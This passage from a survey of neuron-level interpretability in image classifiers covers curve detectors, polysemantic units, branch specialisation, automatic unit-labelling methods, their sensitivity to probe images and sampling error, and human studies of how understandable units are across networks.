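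### A few units in depth or every unit by score

The team expected to spend a week studying the ten curve detectors, but the work took months. Network Dissection can score every unit in a network within hours. The two approaches address different questions, and each could help with a weakness of the other.

Scoring every unit by the same rule can show how common detectors are. But Network Dissection can't identify curve detectors, because Broden has no shape labels. Its best match for unit 372 in mixed3b is cats, although close study suggests the unit responds to whiskers pointing left. Gale and colleagues' volunteers would also have missed the curve detectors, because a shape shared by the images didn't count.

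Close study can correct such labels, but it can't show how many units would pass the same tests. Curves were a favourable case because they are easy to draw, the units form a neat family, and few layers separate them from the image. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. This is the team's informal judgement of its own work, with no fixed threshold, so it isn't comparable to a count of detectors.

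The team also applied the approach to units that none of its members had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes early units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, a pattern that often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurred background.

Olah and colleagues traced how the network's higher layers recognise dog heads. Over several layers, one group of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. Later units combine the two groups and respond to heads facing either way. When the team removed a unit for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. This error depends on direction, as the team expected, so it supports their account better than a general loss of accuracy would. However, a single reported edit doesn't show how often such predictions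 succeed.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthesised images contain whiskers, furry legs and car bodies as separate patterns, so a general category like "shiny things" can't explain the combination. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. Network Dissection might label this unit only as a cat detector or only as a car detector.

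Polysemantic units make connections much harder to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Some may be useful to the network, while others may be side effects.

The network seems to create some of these mixtures from units that are easier to interpret. One unit in mixed4c detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units.

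In a simplified example, a car activates each of 16 dog units at 0.25, and a later unit with a threshold of 0.5 adds up their activations with weights of 0.25. The total for a car is 16 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. A dog that activates one of the units at 1 contributes only 0.25, which is below the threshold. Three fully active dog units would contribute 0.75 and wrongly activate the later unit, so the method works only if few dog units are active at once.

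A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this idea in very small networks, where they knew in advance which features the data contained. Nobody has a list of the features for InceptionV1, and the car example alone doesn't show how much of the mixing comes from superposition.

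### Parallel branches

Within an Inception module, the units in one branch receive nothing from the other branches until the next module. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that related units often occur in the same branch. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in its 5 × 5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of being there, the probability of this result would be

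(96 / 480)³⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

Similarly, all nine units in mixed3a that distinguish colour from black and white are in its 5 × 5 branch, which has 32 of the 256 units. The corresponding probability is (1/8)⁹, or about one in 134 million. These numbers overstate the evidence somewhat, because units in a family share the same inputs and don't end up in a branch independently, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

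Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation. The 5 × 5 branch has the largest filters in each module, and large filters may be better for detecting curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the branch specialises in colour in mixed3a but in curves in mixed3b, even though the two layers are adjacent and have fairly similar features. Filter size alone can't explain that difference, but it could still influence which features end up in the branch.

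AlexNet provides a cleaner test because its two branches have filters of the same size. Its designers created the branches by splitting the first layers between two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch learned black-and-white edges and the other learned colours, and this also happened when researchers retrained the network. Voss and colleagues suggest that the early part of a branch learns features useful to the later part, which learns to use the features available, so a small initial difference grows during training.

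They also looked for the same grouping in networks without a split at that point. In another version of InceptionV1, they analysed the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers. The main pattern was that colour units and black-and-white units tended to connect to different units in the next layer. Branches may therefore make an existing division easier to see. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) calls the earlier observations qualitative and offers a mathematical account of how gradient descent produces specialisation. Its examples include networks that generate animal images and separate fur, whiskers and spots into different branches.

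### Directions in place of units

Polysemantic units led researchers back to the question that Fong and Vedaldi had asked of AlexNet: whether combinations of units match concepts better than single units do. Olah and colleagues had already defined a feature as a direction, even though most of their examples were single units. Fong and Vedaldi needed labelled images to find their combinations. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations, can find them without labels. For a list of activations a, it computes

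f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Vf + c

and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f

The first term makes the reconstruction â close to the original activations. The second keeps most values in f at or near zero, so the autoencoder represents each image with a few active features. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, and there can be more features than units.

Gorton applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). The curve units in mixed3b don't cover all orientations evenly. They leave two large gaps and some smaller ones, partly filled by units that respond to two different orientations. The autoencoder revealed additional curve detectors in these gaps and separated some polysemantic units into more interpretable features. Counting curve units had therefore underestimated how well the layer represents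 curves, even though these units are among the most closely studied in any image network.

The autoencoder may have created the new detectors by combining neighbouring ones. A curve halfway between two preferred orientations activates both units, so their sum can detect the orientation between them. Summing works less well for the large gaps, where the single-curve units barely respond. Checking whether units in the next layer use the new directions would show whether those directions matter to the network, as the outgoing weights did for the original curve detectors.

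Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to the later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders limit the number of active features by keeping only the k largest values. Voss and colleagues had described the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4a as specialising in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but had not classified enough of the layer's units to measure this. Bozoukov gives examples of specialisation in the 5 × 5 branches of all five layers and in one 1 × 1 branch.

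He also reports that similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size in different layers. This makes filter size harder to dismiss as an explanation for the grouping, because the argument against it relied on the 5 × 5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b specialising in different features. Training an InceptionV1 with the same filter size in every branch would help to settle the question. If curves were still concentrated in one branch, the separation between branches would be enough to explain the grouping.

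## ResNets and automatic unit descriptions: the choice of probe images

The work on InceptionV1 relied on people studying a few units closely. Other researchers have tried to describe every unit automatically, as Network Dissection does, but with richer descriptions than a single label from Broden. They often test their methods on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, or both.

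*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used the ResNet-18. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used both networks, and *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used both and added vision transformers. Mu and Andreas chose scene recognition because Network Dissection had already shown that simple labels describe such a network's units reasonably well. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, give "following prior work" as their reason for using the same kind of ResNet-18. They probably also chose it because they ran NetDissect Lite, which is quick on a network of this size.

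Most of the results below come from the last convolutional stage, which has 512 units in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

### Logical combinations of concepts

Network Dissection names a unit after the one concept with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas look for a formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT:

1. Compute the unit's mask from its top 0.5% of activations, as in Network Dissection.
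2. Score each of the 1,105 concepts labelled in the ADE20K images and keep the ten best.
3. Extend each of these ten with every concept in turn, score the new formulas and again keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas contain up to ten concepts.

This procedure is called beam search. Joining three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT gives about 12 billion possible formulas, but one step of the search scores only about 33,000. The search can miss the best formula because it may discard, at an early step, a low-scoring shorter formula that would have led to it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula.

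The mean IoU of the ResNet-18's units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that included tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields reached 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 random units and judged that 69% were meaningful combinations and 31% included unrelated concepts. In 50 of the 88 meaningful formulas, the words were related. Another 28 listed things that look alike, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which the team interpreted as vertical rails. The remaining ten narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for unit 483. This sorting is subjective, since a reader can find something in common among the objects in many sets. Showing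 the "cradle" unit new pictures of vertical rails would be a better test of that interpretation.

Longer formulas also have an advantage in the scoring. Suppose a formula overlaps the mask in I pixels and their union is U. Adding a concept with OR brings in i new pixels inside the mask and o outside it:

new IoU = (I + i) / (U + o)

Suppose a formula has intersection I and union U with the unit's mask, and adding a concept brings in i new pixels inside the mask and o outside it. The mask is already part of the union, so only o increases the denominator, and the score rises whenever i/o is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, only 5.6% of the added pixels need to lie inside the mask. An unrelated concept would have about 0.5% of its pixels there, so the added concepts usually have some connection with the unit, but it can be weak. With over a thousand concepts to try at each step, a few small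 ones may also pass by chance. Scoring the finished formulas on images not used in the search would show how much of the improvement is real.

The word NOT in a unit's description can be misleading. "NOT blue" means that the unit's mask rarely overlaps blue pixels in the probe images. As Hesse and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that blue suppresses the unit. To test that, an experimenter would have to add blue to an image and see whether the activation falls.

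The formulas also describe only a unit's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each.

### Matching units to words

Compositional explanations still need images with pixel-by-pixel labels. CLIP-Dissect replaces the labels with CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the product of two lists is high when the image fits the text. The method has three steps:

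1. Compute this product for every probe image and every word in a vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record the unit's activation for every probe image, averaged over the activation map.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of high and low products best matches the unit's activations.

Of the four ways of measuring the match that Oikarinen and Weng tried, the best overall was SoftWPMI. For word t and a given unit, it computes

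score(t) = Σ log[1 + wᵢ (p(t|xᵢ) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

where p(t|xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image xᵢ. The weight wᵢ depends on how strongly the image activates the unit. It falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The last term lowers the score of words that fit many units in the layer, with p(t) measuring how well the word fits them on average and λ set to 1.

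If CLIP gives a word a probability of zero for the strongest image, that image contributes log 0.002, or −6.2. For the hundredth image, the contribution is log 0.03, or −3.5. A mismatch therefore counts heavily against a word, especially near the top of the ranking, but doesn't rule it out.

Only 100 images affect the first term, so the descriptions have the same weakness as the Mechanical Turk labels based on the top 60. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images lower in the ranking and found that many in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the description.

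CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of the ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware. Two evaluators judged the labels for 50 random units in each of five layers of both networks. They found a good match for 65.5%, counting "maybe" as half. In a larger study, Mechanical Turk workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, only about one point higher than the 2.61 they gave randomly chosen words.

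Averaging the activation map discards the location of the response, so the method can label a unit that detects a pattern with the name of an object that has it. For example, it labelled one early unit in a ResNet-152 "zebra", though the unit probably detects stripes. It also missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

### Testing descriptions on generated images

Ji and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a description as a hypothesis and test it on new images. Their method, SIEVE, works on the layer before the classifier:

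1. Select units with a clear preference, for which the 99th percentile of activation is more than ten times the median. For each unit, take the 20 images that activate it most.
2. Crop these images to the active region and group similar crops. For each group, use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting phrases from a list.
3. Generate pictures of each phrase with a text-to-image program. Measure the activation rate, which is the share of pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of the probe images do. Discard phrases whose rate is below the average.

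SIEVE proposed two phrases for unit 162 of a ResNet-18. Pictures of "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, but pictures of "small round beards" had a rate of only 0.26.

With a vocabulary of 3,000 common words, the average activation rate on the ResNet-50 was 86.3% for SIEVE and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. On the ResNet-18, with scene images from Places365 as the probe, the rates were 84.4% and 56.9%. However, SIEVE's averages are higher because they leave out the phrases that did worse than average. With those phrases included, its rate on the ResNet-50 was 72.9%, still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect. Part of that lead may come from SIEVE's first step, which removes units without a clear preference.

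Generated images let researchers test a description on pictures that they didn't choose for activating the unit. But these pictures are also a probe dataset with its own biases. When Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the generated pictures looked quite different from real ones, and SIEVE's activation rate fell to 75.5%.

LINE uses generated images both to search for descriptions and to test them. A language model proposes a concept, a text-to-image program draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, it suggests a more general term for the highest-scoring concepts, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label. In one example from Zaigrajew and colleagues, the search started with "pool table", but pictures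 of "weightlifting" later activated the unit more strongly.

### One unit, two probe datasets

A unit's description can change with the probe images, even when the network and the method stay the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on their ResNet-18, once with Broden's 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with its 10,103 images from Pascal. Of the 123 units they labelled, 60 received very different labels with the two sets of images. The table shows five of the ten examples they publish.

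| Unit | Best label in ADE20K | IoU | Best label in Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The first two units have similar labels in both collections, but the other three don't. Unit 239 passes the 0.04 threshold for a pool-table detector in ADE20K and for a horse detector in Pascal. It may respond to both, or to something that pool tables and horses have in common in these photographs.

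Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such units are polysemantic. They note that the label from one collection usually has an IoU below 0.04 in the other, which seems to count against this explanation. But IoU also falls when a concept is rarer, even if the unit responds to it in the same way.

Suppose that horses cover 0.5% of the pixels in Pascal. The unit's mask also covers about 0.5%, so an IoU of 0.171 means that it covers 29% of the horse pixels, or 0.146% of all pixels:

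0.146 / (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.146) = 0.171

The frequency of horses in the two collections isn't given, but dogs are 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20K (12.0% against 0.5%). If the same is true of horses, they cover only 0.021% of the pixels in ADE20K. A mask that again covers 29% of the horse pixels now has an IoU of

0.006 / (0.5 + 0.021 − 0.006) = 0.012

The unit responds to horses exactly as before, but "horse" is now far below the threshold and scores lower than "pool table". A low score in the second collection therefore doesn't rule out that the unit is polysemantic. For the same reason, a higher score doesn't make "horse" the better description. Showing the unit equal numbers of horses and pool tables would be more informative.

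The problem also extends beyond single units. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction in the network's activations from each of the two image collections. Both directions usually detected the concept well, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles.

CLIP-Dissect also depends on its probe images. Oikarinen and Weng showed this on the output layer of the ResNet-50, where each unit stands for a known class and so has a correct label. They used the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary and changed only the images.

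| Probe images | Output units with the correct label |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

CIFAR-100 consists of tiny pictures in 100 classes, none of which is a dog or a bird. With these as probe images, CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, apparently because CLIP also scores these as more similar to a heron than the other pictures. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept that never appears has an IoU of zero. However, CLIP-Dissect can also describe a hidden unit as detecting something that none of the probe images shows, and hidden units have no class names to check the descriptions against.

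Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images, which for a Places365 network means preferring ADE20K to Pascal. The results on the output layer support this recommendation. However, such images may not reveal how a unit responds to things the network rarely saw in training.

### Sampling error and resampling

Two random samples of the same kind of photograph can also lead to different descriptions. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated limits on this kind of error. Take the accuracy of a description, which is the share of images where the unit is active and the concept present, or neither. With |C| candidate concepts and n randomly drawn images, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every concept's measured accuracy is within

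r = √[log(2|C| / δ) / 2n]

of the value for an unlimited supply of such images. For other measures, fewer images count towards n. Only images that contain the concept count for recall, and only images where the unit is active or the concept is present count for IoU.

The table applies the formula to Broden's 1,197 concepts with δ = 0.05. The number of images for IoU is an assumption, and IoU here compares whole images instead of pixels.

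| Measure | Images that count | Largest error (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 63,305 | 0.009 |
| IoU | 3,500 | 0.039 |
| Recall for an average scene concept | 38 | 0.38 |

These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors are usually smaller. Still, they show that even a large probe dataset can contain too few examples of a rare concept. Vocabulary size affects r much less than the number of images does. Going from 1,197 concepts to 20,000 words increases r by only 12%, while using four times as many images halves it.

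To measure how stable descriptions are in practice, Yan and colleagues resampled the probe dataset by drawing images from it at random until they had as many as before, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. They then relabelled the units. They repeated this procedure 100 times in their main experiment. The table shows how often a unit received its most common label, averaged over units.

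| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

On the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gives a unit a label other than its most common one in about a third of the runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on this network because it uses the location of the unit's response. This can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection is far less stable on ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues found that few ConvNeXt units match any concept. If no label fits a unit well, small changes in the probe images can easily change which label ranks first.

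Yan and colleagues propose reporting the set of labels that covers most of the runs instead of a single label. On the ResNet-50, covering 90% of the runs took an average of 3.1 labels for CLIP-Dissect and 2.1 for Network Dissection. They also derive a minimum probability that such a set contains the right concept, assuming the concept is in the vocabulary and scores higher than all others by a fixed margin.

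A stable label can still be wrong, since a program that labelled every unit "dog" would be perfectly stable. Resampling also can't add kinds of photographs that the collection lacks, so unit 239 could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 samples from ADE20K and "horse" in all 100 from Pascal.

### Which scores are comparable

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, offers a framework for comparing labelling methods. According to Yan and colleagues, the framework divides each method into three parts: how it represents a unit's activity, where its concept labels come from, and how it measures similarity. The paper also proposes two tests for the similarity measures.

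The measures need testing, as an example shows. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs includes 500 of animals, of which 100 show dogs, and 10 of those dogs are poodles. A unit is active for all the dog photographs and no others. The correct description is "dog", while "poodle" is too narrow and "animal" too broad. AUC is the probability that a random image that fits the description activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't, with ties counting as half.

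| Measure | "dog" | "poodle" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fitting images that activate the unit | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Share of activating images that fit | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.1% | 96% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Only IoU clearly separates the correct description from the other two. SIEVE's activation rate corresponds to the first row, so it can't show whether a phrase is too narrow. The evaluators of CLIP-Dissect judged labels by each unit's top images, which corresponds to the second row and can't show whether a label is too broad. Accuracy had the smallest sampling error in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but it hardly distinguishes the three descriptions.

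Different measures can also favour different methods on the same units. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with Describe-and-Dissect, a method that uses a language model to summarise captions of a unit's top images. On 100 units of the Places365 ResNet-18, LINE had the higher AUC (0.93 against 0.85), but Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation between a unit's activations and how well each image fitted its label (0.064 against 0.051). Each method also led on the same measure in the ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The AUC probably favours LINE, because it comes from a benchmark that uses generated images and LINE chooses its labels by how strongly generated images activate the unit. Both correlations are very low, which suggests that neither method's labels explain much of the units' activity over all images.

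Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on the same 267 output units of the ResNet-18, with Broden as both the probe dataset and the vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect found the correct class name for 58.1% of the units and Network Dissection for 43.8%. Because only the method differed, this is good evidence that CLIP-Dissect is better at labelling output units, though the result may not hold for hidden units.

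Scores from separate papers are much harder to compare, even when the settings look identical. Oikarinen and Weng and Ji and colleagues both ran CLIP-Dissect on the output layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, with ImageNet validation images and a 3,000-word vocabulary. Both then used CLIP to measure how similar the resulting labels were to the true class names. Oikarinen and Weng report an average similarity of 0.746, while Ji and colleagues report 0.787. The 0.041 difference is about nine times SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in Ji and colleagues' table. Network Dissection also scores higher in the newer paper, so the cause may be something that affects all methods, such as different network weights or a different version of CLIP.

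## Whether people understand units better in newer networks

Labelling programs measure how well a word fits a unit, not how well a person understands the unit. To measure understanding, researchers borrowed a task from experimental psychology, in which people try to predict what a unit will respond to. If units in deeper or newer networks are easier to understand, people should predict their responses more accurately.

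### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. One side of the screen shows reference images that activate a unit strongly, and the other shows images that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from near the top of the unit's activation range and one from near the bottom. The participant picks the photograph that activates the unit more, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants don't have to name what the unit responds to, so the task also works for units that Broden has no label for, such as curve units.

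The team tested whether synthesised images help people understand channels of InceptionV1, and included ImageNet photographs as a simple baseline. To their surprise, the photographs helped more.

| Reference images | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 participants) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 participants) | 72% | 91% |
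| One strong, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants were close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The result for synthesised images dropped by ten points from the first experiment to the second, so the size of the photographs' advantage is less certain than its direction. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

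One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the two test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but participants can predict a unit's response correctly without knowing what causes it. For example, a participant who sees many clocks among the photographs for a curve unit, and wrongly concludes that the unit detects clocks, will still correctly choose a new photograph of a clock.

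### Nine networks compared

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave the same task to many more people, using units from nine networks. The smallest and oldest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights. The others were ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B (89 million weights), a ViT-B vision transformer, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The CLIP versions were trained on 400 million captioned images, while ImageNet has about 1 million images.

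For each network, the team repeatedly picked a random layer and then a random unit from it, until they had 84 units. Drawing units directly would have selected mostly units from late layers, which tend to be wider. At least 63 Mechanical Turk workers per network judged 40 pairs of photographs each, so every unit received 30 answers. Across all conditions, the team collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the checks for attention and care.

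With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did no better with any other network than with GoogLeNet, and slightly worse with ConvNeXt and ViT, though most differences between networks weren't significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones weren't easier to understand. Photographs were again more helpful than synthesised images for every network tested with both.

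The team chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest of practical importance, so smaller differences may exist. The choice of layers may also have favoured GoogLeNet. Its units all came from the outputs of Inception modules, while the ResNet units could also come from inside a block, where Godfrey and colleagues found units no easier to interpret than random mixtures.

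### Less extreme photographs

The 80% figure applies only to the extreme ends of a unit's range. The strongly activating photograph in each pair was among the 200 that activated the unit most, out of 1.28 million training images. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme pairs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, but still took the reference images from the extremes.

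Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile ranks around 12,800th, 64 times as far down the list as the 200th, though the team describes this as a small change in difficulty. The result fits Gale and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's units are less selective than they appear from their top images.

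Testing people on the 99th percentile could be unfair if a unit's strongest responses had a different cause from its moderate ones. The team found that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and took this as a sign that the test was fair. However, a unit that responds strongly to buses and moderately to many other things could also have a smooth distribution. Units that people understood well in the easy version of the test weren't always easy to understand in the harder versions, so a high score on extreme images is weak evidence that people understand the rest of a unit's range.

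### A score without participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that measures how similar two images look and that its developers had tuned to human judgements. The result is the machine interpretability score, which works as follows:

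1. For a test photograph q and a set of nine reference images E, compute the average similarity, s(q, E).
2. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ the strong and weak references. Compute

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

3. Convert D into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

4. Average p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

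D is large if the strong photograph resembles the strong references and the weak one resembles the weak references. The constant α is the only adjustable number, and the team set it using 5% of the units that people had judged. They give its value as 0.16, but this makes sense only if D is divided by α, not multiplied by it. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so D can't exceed 4. Multiplying by 0.16 would therefore limit the score to 0.65, while the reported averages go up to 0.99. With division, a D of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.87.

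The score correlated well with people's accuracy, at 0.98 across the nine networks and 0.80 across single units. With thirty answers per unit, the human data contain some random error, and the team estimated that even a perfect score would reach only about 0.82 across single units. Two older similarity measures, based on AlexNet and VGG-16, ranked the nine networks equally well but did worse on single units, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.70. Agreement on a ranking of nine networks is therefore a weak test of such a score.

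As a stronger test, the team used the score to predict which units people would find easiest and hardest among those nobody had yet judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in GoogLeNet, did the same for ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units.

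The score measures whether the photographs that activate a unit most look alike and differ from those that activate it least. It doesn't identify what the photographs have in common, so the clocks that activate the curve unit would also raise its score. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

### What the score found in 835 networks

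Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to 835 networks. The average unit scored between about 0.80 and 0.91, depending on the network, and GoogLeNet ranked first. The team excluded the first and last layers and units whose activation never changed, and in vision transformers they tested only certain linear layers. GoogLeNet's good result no longer seems to depend on a favourable choice of layers, at least when it is compared with other convolutional networks.

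Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores, which means many accurate networks still score fairly well. The human experiment on nine networks had found no such decline with photographs as references, perhaps because it included too few networks and units.

The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every network. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units scoring just above 0.5, meaning the photographs that activated each of these units most strongly had almost nothing visible in common.

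Across a network's layers, scores on average started high, fell over the first fifth, rose steadily through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. The overall correlation between score and depth was 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers, but the team calculated it from the averages of 30 groups of layers, which hides most of the variation between individual layers. In the human data, later layers were clearly easier to understand only in the two CLIP networks.

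Wider layers also had higher scores. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation with width was 0.94, but it was calculated from only five group averages. Width here is relative to other layers in the same network, and later layers are usually wider, so depth could explain part of the effect. A proof by Zhou and Klindt gives a theoretical reason to expect some effect from width itself. They showed for a simplified model that if a classification task has more independent variables than a layer has units, the layer can't represent them all without distortion. A wider layer has less need for units that each respond to several things.

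### Vision foundation models

The most recent human study, from 2026, tests foundation models, which are networks trained on very large image collections for general use. Colin and colleagues first looked for a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry little information about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out one photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

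In the original task, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ViT-B/32 beat its new baseline by about 26 points and ResNet-50 beat its own by 23, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room for improvement above its baseline. It achieved 23/40 = 57.5% of the possible improvement, and ViT-B/32 achieved 26.4/46.4 = 56.9%, which is practically a tie. The correction casts doubt on small differences between networks, but it supports the finding that no network is much easier to understand than another. Ruling out a photograph also may not be a flaw, since knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is part of understanding it.

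For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others and compared six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from captions. Because some units respond to several things, the team tested features that sparse autoencoders found in each network's final representation instead of single units. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most for classifying it.

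Participants saw a synthesised image for the feature, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps marking the active regions. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. To score a click, the team took p, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and p_μ, the same share for the average heatmap value:

score = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p is below p_μ

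score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

For example, a click with p = 0.91 scores 0.85 if p_μ is 0.70. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance level, but a random click would score 0.75 − 0.5 p_μ on average, which is 0.40 in this example. Features that are active in a small area usually have a higher p_μ, so random clicks score lower on them than on features spread over the whole image.

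Other participants described the feature in their own words. The team used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the active regions (plausibility), and a language program to measure how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). After quality checks, they analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table gives click scores as percentages. The last column shows the scores for the same clicks using a second kind of heatmap.

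| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Click score, second heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 64.9 |

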